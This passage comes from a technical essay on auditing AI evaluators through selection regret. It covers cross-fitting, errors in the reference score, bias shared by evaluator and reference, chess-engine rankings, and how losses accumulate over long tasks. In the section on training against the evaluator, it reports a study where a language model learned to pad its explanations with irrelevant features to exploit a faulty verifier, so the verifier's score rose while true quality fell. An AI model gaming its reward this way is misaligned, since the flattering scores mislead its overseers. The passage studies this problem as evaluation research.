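The naive estimate of regret comes from the ordinary calculation, which uses all the data both to pick the best candidate and to score it. The highest measured score is always at least as high as the truly best candidate's measured score, which equals that candidate's true score on average. The naive estimate is therefore at or above true regret on average.

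With cross-fitting, lucky errors in half A affect which candidate the auditor picks but not its score in half B. That score averages the picked candidate's true value, which can't exceed the value of the truly best candidate. The cross-fitted estimate is therefore at or below true regret on average:

average cross-fitted estimate ≤ true regret ≤ average naive estimate.

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the corresponding inequalities for estimates of the best option's value.

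The table shows how wide this bracket can be. One of four candidates is better than the other three by the amount in the first column, and the system has chosen one of those three. The noise in a candidate's average is σ over all the data and √2σ over each half.

| True regret | Average naive estimate | Average cross-fitted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0σ | 0 |
| 1σ | 1.4σ | 0.5σ |
| 2σ | 2.1σ | 1.4σ |
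| 3σ | 3.0σ | 2.5σ |

Cross-fitting is unbiased when the candidates are tied, which is when the naive estimate does worst. When one candidate is clearly better, the naive estimate is closer to the truth, because cross-fitting picks a candidate using only half the data and sometimes picks the wrong one. Van Hasselt shows that cross-validation, which uses the same idea, can be more biased than the naive estimate, and that no estimator is unbiased in every case. Using more of the data to pick the best candidate reduces cross-fitting's downward bias, but leaves less data to score that candidate, which makes the result noisier.

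Reporting both estimates shows how much of the apparent regret depends on noise. In the Cosmos Policy audit, for example, the estimated opportunity for better selection was 7.1 points without cross-fitting and 1.4 with it. The two estimates bracket the true regret on average, so in a small audit either one could fall on the wrong side of it.

A cross-fitted estimate can be negative even though true regret can't. The auditor should leave negative estimates in the average, since replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias. Cross-fitting doesn't fix the large-regret fraction, because the estimate for a single decision is still noisy and noise alone can push it over the threshold.

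### A regret that cross-fitting removed

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, the study of prompt-writing software mentioned earlier, calculated both estimates. The prompts told a language model how to identify toxic comments in six languages. For each of 12 runs, the researchers compared the prompt the software returned with the other prompts from that run, using up to 1,000 test comments. The reference score was the prompt's accuracy in its worst language, with toxic and harmless comments weighted equally.

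The naive regret averaged 2.1 points, which suggests that the software often rejected a better prompt. When the researchers cross-fitted with 200 random half-splits of the test comments, the average regret fell to −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 1.1. Before running the study, they had predicted a cross-fitted regret of at least 2 points.

Estimates for individual runs were much less certain. In the run with the apparent loss of 6.8 points, the cross-fitted estimate was still 4.7 points, which chance could explain (p = 0.15). In four other runs, the returned prompt also had the highest test score, so naive regret was zero. The cross-fitted estimates for those runs ranged from −0.5 to −3.0 points.

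The paper describes the cross-fitted estimate as free of selection bias and concludes that the test rules out an average regret above 1.1 points. That is slightly too strong, because cross-fitting tends to underestimate regret whenever it can pick the wrong candidate. The bracket also requires unbiased measurements, but the worst-language score is biased downward because noise lowers the minimum of six measured accuracies on average. The researchers interpret the result as showing that the prompts were nearly equal. If they were, neither problem is likely to hide a large regret.

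Changing the reference score probably had a larger effect than cross-fitting error. When the researchers measured accuracy on whichever class was harder, toxic or harmless, the cross-fitted regret was 2.4 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.3. They attribute this to the software selecting prompts by a different measure. Even an audit without noise could give a misleading answer if it used the wrong reference score.

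### How far a wrong reference can mislead

If the reference errors are small, so is their effect on regret. Let T(c) be a candidate's true value and r(c) its reference score. Suppose that r is within ε of T for three candidates:

- the one the system chose
- the truly best one
- the apparently best one, which has the highest reference score

Then measured regret differs from true regret by at most 2ε.

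For the upper limit, replace each reference score with the true value and allow for the largest possible error:

measured regret = r(apparently best) − r(chosen)
≤ [T(apparently best) + ε] − [T(chosen) − ε]
≤ true regret + 2ε.

The last step holds because no candidate has a higher true value than the truly best one. For the lower limit, use the fact that no candidate has a higher reference score than the apparently best one:

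measured regret ≥ r(truly best) − r(chosen)
≥ [T(truly best) − ε] − [T(chosen) + ε]
= true regret − 2ε.

If measured regret is 0.15 and ε is 0.05, true regret lies between 0.05 and 0.25. Errors common to all the candidates cancel, so measured regret can't be wrong by more than the spread of the errors.

A credible value for ε is hard to find. A reference's average accuracy on ordinary answers is not enough to set it. The reference may be accurate to within 0.05 on most answers and still badly overrate the one it scores highest, since an answer can come first because of a large error. Experts could rescore the chosen answer and the reference's top answer in a sample of decisions. They would also need to check some of the other answers, because the reference may underrate the truly best one.

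### When both evaluators like long answers

The bound gives little protection when the learned evaluator and the reference share a strong bias. In the earlier example with eight answers, the evaluator added 0.05 to an answer's score for every 100 words. It chose an 800-word answer worth 0.60 over a 100-word answer worth 0.80, so true regret was 0.20. The table shows what an audit would report if the reference also gave a bonus for length.

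| Reference bonus per 100 words | Reference score, 800-word answer | Reference score, 100-word answer | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0 |

When the reference has 60% of the evaluator's bias, the measured regret shows none of the loss. The 2ε bound still holds in the last row, but the reference overrates the longer answer by 0.24, so the bound allows a true regret of up to 0.48. Someone who assumed that the reference was accurate to within 0.05 would wrongly conclude that true regret was at most 0.10.

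Collecting more scores from the same reference wouldn't expose the problem, and neither would cross-fitting, because both halves of the data contain the same bonus. The shuffling test for errors that follow length would also miss some or all of it, since that test defines an error as a difference from the reference. A bias in the opposite direction exaggerates regret. If the reference subtracted 0.01 per 100 words, measured regret would rise to 0.27.

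A reward model and a stronger language-model judge may share biases if they learn from similar human preferences. To test for a shared bias, an auditor could ask experts to compare short and long answers of similar quality, or add irrelevant text to some answers and check whether the reference scores rise. Either test can detect only a bias that the auditor already suspects.

### Chess champions and a weaker engine

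Chess researchers have argued about this problem for years. Guid and Bratko compared world champions in *Computers choose* (2006) using Crafty, a chess program. For each move a champion played in a title match, they subtracted Crafty's evaluation of that move from its evaluation of the move Crafty preferred. The average difference is the champion's mean regret, with the legal moves as the candidate pool, the champion as the chooser and Crafty as the reference. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average.

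Many readers objected that Crafty was weaker than the players it was used to judge. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, argued that the method measured which champion played most like Crafty. By definition, Crafty would come first with zero regret, and programs that could easily beat it would score worse because they would often choose different moves. Riis cites a winning bishop move by Garry Kasparov against Nigel Short, which Crafty rated more than two pawns below its preferred move and did not list among its 20 best moves.

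Guid and Bratko answered with a numerical example in a letter published alongside Riis's review. Three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the program finds it 70% of the time. Each position has ten inferior moves, and a player who errs is equally likely to choose any of them. The program then agrees with a player either when both find the best move or when both make the same mistake. If p is the player's accuracy and q the program's, the rate of agreement is

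p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) ÷ 10.

This gives 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The figures are too low but put the players in the right order, and the third player gets no benefit from being as accurate as the program. A reference can therefore rank choosers correctly even when it is weaker than all of them.

However, the example assumes that the player and the program make their mistakes independently, while Riis's objection was partly that some players think like the program. Suppose that half of the third player's mistakes are the moves the program chooses. Both find the best move in 55% of positions and make the same mistake in another 15%, so they agree 70% of the time, and the weakest player now appears to be the best.

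Guid and Bratko tested the objection with three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, at many search depths. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports that every engine ranked Capablanca first, followed by a control group of other champions, then Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz. An earlier statistical analysis by Guid, Perez and Bratko had found that champions with clearly different scores were unlikely to change places under a stronger engine.

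The order of closely ranked players was less stable. Anatoly Karpov ranked ahead of Kasparov with Crafty but behind him with Rybka 3, which also gave Bobby Fischer a much better rating than Crafty did. Guid and Bratko conclude that an engine's style may affect the rankings, but only to a limited extent. The average scores also varied considerably between engines, so a champion's regret in pawns is much less reliable than a large difference in rank.

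These results make it unlikely that Capablanca's score was merely a quirk of Crafty. They don't rule out a bias shared by all four engines, which work in broadly similar ways. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes a later analysis in which Jean-Marc Alliot ran a strong engine on more than two million positions. A stronger engine should make fewer errors, but its remaining errors could still be related to a player's style.

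Even with a perfect reference, regret would depend partly on how difficult the decisions are. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that quieter players tend to score better than those who steer the game into difficult positions. Guid and Bratko found that Capablanca's positions tended to be less complex, so his low regret may partly reflect easier decisions. Similarly, an evaluator looks better when its pools contain few bad candidates.

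### Auditing with two unlike references

A second reference is most useful when its errors have different causes from those of the first. For code, an auditor might combine automated tests with an experienced reviewer. For chess endgames, the auditor could check an engine against a tablebase. Two language-model judges trained on similar data are a weaker combination, even if both are accurate on average.

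The auditor should first calculate regret separately under each reference, using the same pools and choices. High regret under both is hard to attribute to a fault in just one reference. Low regret under both is reassuring only to the extent that the references are unlikely to share a bias. If the results differ, people can examine the decisions where the difference is largest.

The 2ε bound provides a further check. Suppose the auditor believes both references are accurate to within 0.05. One gives a regret of 0.02, so true regret should be at most 0.12. The other gives 0.30, so true regret should be between 0.20 and 0.40. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one reference is less accurate than the auditor believed.

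Using one reference to pick the best candidate and the other to score it works like cross-fitting. It prevents a candidate's lucky error under the first reference from inflating its score, provided that the second doesn't share the error. But it can miss a loss. In the length example, suppose one reference is unbiased and the other adds 0.03 per 100 words. The 800-word answer that the system chose scores highest under the biased reference, so picking with that reference gives zero regret whichever reference is used for scoring. Picking the 100-word answer with the unbiased reference and scoring with the biased one gives a regret of −0.01. Using the unbiased reference for both steps gives the correct value of 0.20.

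### Checking decisions with the model that made them

If the decision model is also used as the reference, the two share the same errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that related methods are common in research on business and policy decisions. Of the 55 *Management Science* papers they examined that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, all but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions.

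One application is matching refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Published studies had estimated that better matching could raise employment by 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembled the real setting, except that no matching policy could do better than random assignment. The usual evaluation method still estimated gains of around 60%. The method could therefore have produced the published gains without any real benefit, though this doesn't show that those gains were false.

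Researchers often defend such estimates by training the model that makes the decisions on one half of the data and the model that evaluates those decisions on the other half. This removes the effect of chance errors particular to one half, but not a bias that the training method produces in both.

Suppose people with a rare occupation have a 20% chance of finding work in either of two cities. City A has very few records of them, so training pulls the decision model's estimate towards the city's overall employment rate, and the model predicts 35%. City B has many records of them, and the model's estimate there is correct. The model therefore assigns these people to City A, with a predicted gain of 15 percentage points. A second model, trained in the same way on different records, is likely to make the same mistake and so appear to confirm the gain.

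The paper gives mathematical examples in which the false gain can be arbitrarily large even though the models predict well on held-out data, the original assignments were random and the data were split. A model that is accurate on past assignments can still produce a false gain because the new policy may favour the cases where the model is wrong.

When past assignments were random, Bastani and colleagues recommend inverse probability weighting on held-out data. This method uses only the cases where the past assignment matches the new policy's choice, and weights each by one divided by the probability of that assignment. If ten cities were equally likely, about one case in ten would count, with a weight of ten. The method avoids predicting unobserved outcomes, but using fewer cases can make the estimate very noisy. After seeing the criticism, researchers from one of the original refugee studies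 developed estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

Such records can be used to test whether a policy improves on random assignment, but not to measure its regret directly. Each refugee went to only one city, so nobody observed how that person would have fared in the other nine. The robot studies avoided this problem by restoring a simulator to the same state and testing several movements from it. Outside a simulator, an auditor usually needs a reference that can score the options nobody tried, and must then find out how far to trust those scores.

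## What a regret audit can certify

Suppose a developer audits 1,000 decisions and finds a mean regret of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer wants to conclude that the evaluator is safe to choose with. Written out, the argument is:

1. On the audited decisions, the evaluator chose almost as well as anyone could have from the same pools.
2. Future decisions will resemble the audited ones.
3. The pools will keep their size and source.
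4. The reference scores are sound.
5. Nobody has since trained or tuned anything against the evaluator's scores.
6. Small losses will not add up over a series of decisions.
7. The evaluator is therefore safe to choose with.

The audit supports only the first statement, and only if the reference is sound and every pool contains a safe option. If all the candidates in a pool are equally harmful, the evaluator has zero regret whichever one it selects. The other statements need separate evidence.

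A finding of large regret needs fewer assumptions than a finding of low regret, which certifies the evaluator's selection only under the conditions of the audit. If good measurements show that the system chose an answer worth 0.30 when the pool held one worth 0.90, the evaluator chose badly in that decision, whatever happens later.

Viola's analysis of AutoEval, a system that tests robot policies on real robots, shows how much more data a favourable finding can need than an unfavourable one. AutoEval's automatic scorer picked the best of six policies on all five tasks, so its measured regret was zero. But each success rate came from only 50 trials. The 95% upper limit on regret, allowing for chance error in all the rates, is 30 points, and lowering it to five would take about 1,000 trials per policy and task. With the same 50 trials per rate, Viola could show that selecting policies with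 the SIMPLER simulator loses at least 16.5 points on one task.

Both kinds of finding fail if the reference is wrong, for example because it shares the evaluator's bias towards long answers. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a system needs some verified outcomes. The proof compares two worlds in which every report, learned score and audit reply is the same, but a success in one is a failure in the other. A system that never checks a real outcome behaves identically in both, so it succeeds at most half the time in at least one of them. If the best possible success rate is 90% in each world, the system falls at least 40 points short in that one.

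### From audited decisions to new ones

If the audited decisions are a random sample of those the system will face, statistics can set a limit on future regret. Viola proves that, with 95% confidence,

future mean regret ≤ (√(m + c) + √c)²,

where m is the measured mean regret, T is the number of independent decisions and c is about 1.5/T. Regret must lie between 0 and 1. The proof uses the fact that an average of losses in this range rarely falls far below its true mean R. It falls short by more than 2√(cR) at most 5% of the time. Otherwise R ≤ m + 2√(cR), and solving for R gives the formula.

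The developer's 1,000 decisions with a mean regret of 0.02 give an upper limit of 0.034. With 100 decisions and the same mean, the limit would be 0.096. Viola also calculates how many random tasks it takes to guarantee a regret of at most five points:

| Regret on the audited tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| at most 1 point | 188 |
| at most 2 points | 333 |

These numbers are somewhat cautious. If regret is zero on every audited task, the usual limit after zero observed cases gives the same guarantee from 59 tasks. But the robot validations with full published tables have only 4 to 17 tasks, for which the formula allows a regret of at least 48 points. These validations also use hand-picked tasks, so the formula may not apply to them at all.

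Even a random sample can go out of date when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose 10% of the audited prompts were medical, with a mean regret of 0.06, and the rest were everyday questions, with a mean of 0.005. The overall mean is about 0.01. If medical prompts later make up half the total, the mean rises to about 0.03, even though the evaluator is no worse on either kind. An auditor who reports regret separately for each kind lets others recalculate the mean for their own mix.

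Changes of this sort are common in machine translation. Viola found 55 cases in which the same automatic metric had scored the same language pair in consecutive years of the annual WMT competition. In only 16 of them was the second year's regret no higher than the first's. If the two years had been interchangeable, this would have been true of at least half. A worst-case limit calculated from the first year's correlation held in 53 cases, but such limits were typically about six times the regret measured in the same year.

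### When the options change

An evaluator with zero regret on one set of candidates can have high regret once a candidate is removed. Suppose A, B and C have reference scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the evaluator scores them 0.95, 0.2 and 0.6. It picks A, so regret is zero. If a content filter removes A, the evaluator picks C over B and regret is 0.7. Measuring regret on all three candidates does not reveal that the evaluator misranks B and C, because it scores A above both.

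Viola proves that some pair of candidates always gives the largest regret of any subset. If a larger subset is reduced to the candidate the evaluator picks and the best one, the evaluator still prefers the same candidate, so the regret is unchanged. The auditor can therefore find the worst case by taking, for each task, the largest gap in reference scores among the pairs that the evaluator ties or puts in the wrong order. The average of these gaps over the tasks is the worst possible regret for any reader who has only some of the candidates.

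For one version of the SIMPLER simulator, the loss per task was 1.7 points with all six policies available and 14.2 with the least favourable pair on each task. Restricting the options can increase the loss even more when a developer picks a single policy for all tasks. In AutoEval's comparison with SIMPLER, the simulator ranked the best of six policies first, but using it to choose between the least favourable pair would have lost 36 points. These checks need no new trials. The risk comes mostly from rules that remove particular candidates, such as a filter or a price limit, while drawing fewer random answers usually lowers average regret.

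Adding a candidate can also change regret greatly. Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection*, studied a scorer that used logs of another policy's behaviour to choose among six control policies for a small simulated environment. The scorer subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from each policy's estimated value. The researchers then added a seventh candidate, a copy of the policy that produced the logs, learned from those same logs.

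With 128,000 logged runs, adding the copy as a seventh candidate lowered mean regret from 0.18 to 0.04 across 20 simulated datasets. Both figures measure regret against the best of all seven candidates, and the scores of the original six did not change. Before the addition, the scorer always chose a policy that acts at random. Afterward, it chose the copy in 16 of the 20 datasets. In five new environments, the same addition lowered mean regret from 0.26 to 0.04.

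Adding the copy helped because the logging policy usually took the action with the higher reward. When the researchers swapped the rewards of the two actions, adding the copy raised mean regret from 0.14 to 0.27. Regret rose in four of five environments and did not change in the fifth, but five environments are too few to be sure of the average effect. The experiments use one type of synthetic environment and a simplified version of the scoring method, so the size of the change may differ in other systems.

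Sayah Varg and colleagues also show how much harm an added candidate can do. The system switches to the new candidate only if its learned score is at least as high as the old choice's, so the loss is at most the amount by which the evaluator overrates the new candidate relative to the old one. If every score is within ε of the truth, the loss is at most 2ε. Deliberately low scores don't prevent this loss. For example, an old candidate worth 0.8 but scored 0.1 is replaced by a new one worth 0.3 but scored 0.2.

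Small audits can certify very little about a new option in advance. Viola shows that, for a new option from the same population as the audited ones, a 95% limit on regret needs at least 19 audited options before it can always be informative. If one of 20 options is a decoy that always fails but gets the highest score, and the auditor tests 19 at random, the decoy is left out 5% of the time. The auditor then finds nothing wrong, but adding the decoy makes every choice fail. A 95% limit is allowed to be wrong that often. If the auditor instead tested six of seven options, the decoy would be left out one time in seven, which is too often.

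Real options are rarely this misleading. Viola tested this on the translation data by leaving out one system at a time, which gave 10,599 cases. Putting the system back raised regret in about 19% of these cases, but the worst-case limits calculated without it still held in about 99%.

A team that cannot certify the evaluator's choice can still use the evaluator's scores to pick a few options for real trials. Viola estimates that this would have saved between 21% and 100% of the robot trials in seven of eight validations, compared with testing every policy to the same standard. The estimate treats the published success rates as exact, so the actual savings are less certain.

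### Training against the evaluator

Developers often use an evaluator's scores to train the generator. The generator then learns to produce whatever the evaluator overrates, so errors that were rare in the audit can become common.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) audited several faulty verifiers before training a language model against them. Given a request that an access-control program had allowed or blocked, the model had to explain the result by naming the features that mattered. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered and score every explanation correctly throughout training.

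The table shows how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations before training, and the model's true score after 150 training steps. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the researchers trained the model twice, the score is the average of the two runs.

| Verifier | Wrong preferences | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.871 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 3.0% | 0.825 |
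| Checks that the named features include the relevant ones | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14.3% | 0.663 |
| Checks that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.653 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |

The verifier with 20.8% wrong preferences did not penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to name more of them. In one run, the verifier's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. One explanation from late in the run named eight features when three would have been enough. The researchers deliberately included padded explanations in their audit. An ordinary regret audit uses answers from the current generator, so it would probably have contained fewer padded explanations than the trained model later produced.

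The audit predicted the type of failure better than its size. The verifier that checked only the decision was no better than chance at comparing explanations, but it did less damage than three of the others. It gave almost every answer full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The damage also varied between set-ups. Compared with exact training, the verifier that ignored padding lowered the true score by 0.218 in the original experiment, but by 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later runs with different software and models.

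Selection puts some optimization pressure on an evaluator, even when no model is trained against it. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) cites Jin and Ren's proof that a common kind of statistical guarantee that holds on average across cases can fail for the selected ones. An audit therefore has to measure the answers the system selects, using the same number of candidates as in deployment.

Retraining the evaluator also calls for a new audit, even when the only change is more data. In Sayah Varg and colleagues' original environment, the six-policy scorer's mean regret rose from 0.10 with 2,000 logged runs to 0.18 with 128,000. The training method in *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) certifies which updates to accept, and it starts a new stage of certification whenever the verifier or the model's sampled answers change.

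Repeated audits need fresh data. *Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that train on problems they generate themselves. In each round, a developer may have several updated models and must decide whether to keep one. If the developer uses the same test to pick the highest-scoring of K updates and to decide whether it beats the current model, the paper's upper bound on the chance of accepting a harmful update is K times what it would be with a fresh test. For ten updates, keeping that bound at 5% would take about 77% more questions.

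In experiments on three existing self-training systems, a fresh test lowered the harmful share of accepted updates from 47–77% to 13–16%. Error limits also add up over rounds, so a team that plans 20 audits and wants at most a 5% chance of any false pass could allow each audit a 0.25% chance.

### Small losses over many decisions

A regret that seems negligible for one decision can ruin a long task. The performance difference lemma shows how the losses add up. Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) gives the lemma for endless tasks in which later rewards count for less, and *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) gives it for a task with H decisions.

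Suppose a perfect chooser could take over from the evaluator at any point. In a given situation s, let V(s) be the expected final result if the perfect chooser makes every remaining decision. Let Q(s, c) be the expected result if the system takes candidate c now and the perfect chooser makes the decisions after that. The regret of the current decision is then V(s) − Q(s, chosen), and the lemma says that

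total expected loss = sum of the average regrets at decisions 1 to H.

To see why, suppose the evaluator makes the first few decisions and the perfect chooser makes the rest. Moving the handover one decision later lowers the expected result by that decision's average regret. Moving it one decision at a time from the start of the task to the end leaves the evaluator making every decision, and the reductions add up to the total loss.

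If regret averages ε over H decisions, the total is Hε. A robot that loses one percentage point of its final success rate at each of 30 decisions will succeed 30 percentage points less often than it could have.

The sum is correct only if each regret includes later consequences. Suppose a judge scores a coding agent's edits by how good the code looks right after each edit. An edit that makes the next feature impossible to add could have zero regret by that measure, so the sum would leave out the loss.

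The share of wrong choices can't replace ε either, because some mistakes lose more than others. Suppose a task has 50 steps worth one point each, and the evaluator errs at 1% of them. If each mistake loses one point, the average total loss is 0.5 points. If the first mistake ruins that step and every later one, the average is about 10.9. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that in such tasks the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, because a longer task has more chances for a mistake and more steps that each mistake can ruin.

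Losses grow more slowly with task length when the system can recover from its mistakes. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that if no mistake adds more than a fixed amount μ to the loss, the total loss is at most μ times the average number of mistakes per task. At a given error rate, this limit grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than the square of its length. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies this idea to programs that a language model revises over several turns. A wrong attempt loses at most one point because the next attempt can still be right.

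The audit must also measure regret in situations that the evaluator's own choices lead to. A robot that nudges a bottle out of place faces positions that a skilled operator would never have reached, so an audit of the operator's recordings would miss them. If such positions make up 1% of the audit but 20% of the robot's real decisions, average regret could be up to 20 times the measured figure. Kakade and Langford's guarantee for a learned policy contains a similar factor for the mismatch between two sets of situations.

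The Cosmos Policy results show why multiplying a single-decision figure by the number of decisions in a task is risky. In the single-decision audit, the value selector's deficit was 1.66 points. Ten such losses would total almost 17 points, yet using the selector throughout each task slightly raised success. The two studies covered different sets of tasks, and repeated selection may have led the robot into different situations. Running whole tasks with and without the evaluator avoids these problems.

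Errors can also build up inside a single score when the evaluator is a world model. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (Alagharu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to score algorithms that decide, for example, whom to vaccinate in an epidemic. The paper notes that a model that predicts the next step accurately may still misrank the algorithms over many steps. Its bound on regret depends on both the error per step and the number of steps, so an audit of ten-step predictions would not cover fifty-step ones.

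### What an audit report should contain

Viola proposes a one-page validation card for anyone who publishes an evaluator. It asks for the tables of learned and reference scores, the number of trials behind each reference score, the measured regret, and the decision the evaluator is meant to support. No source that Viola examined stated that decision in full. For a regret audit, a fuller version might include:

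- the decision, the evaluator and generator versions, the number of candidates, the rule for ties, and how the auditor sampled the decisions
- the learned and reference scores of every candidate, or, if these must stay private, the worst-pair loss and each option's average scores
- mean regret with its uncertainty, beside the regret of a random choice and of any default
- the large-regret fraction, with a threshold chosen beforehand and the number of decisions in which a large regret was possible
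- the number of pools with no acceptable candidate
- the evidence that the reference is sound, including checks for biases it may share with the evaluator
- results from whole tasks, if the system chooses repeatedly
- the changes that would require a new audit

The developer with 1,000 audited decisions could then defend a limited claim: on a random sample of October's prompts, with 16 answers to each from a named version of the generator, mean regret was 0.02 according to expert graders, with a 95% upper limit of 0.034. The claim would cover similar prompts as long as the generator, the evaluator and the number of answers stayed the same.
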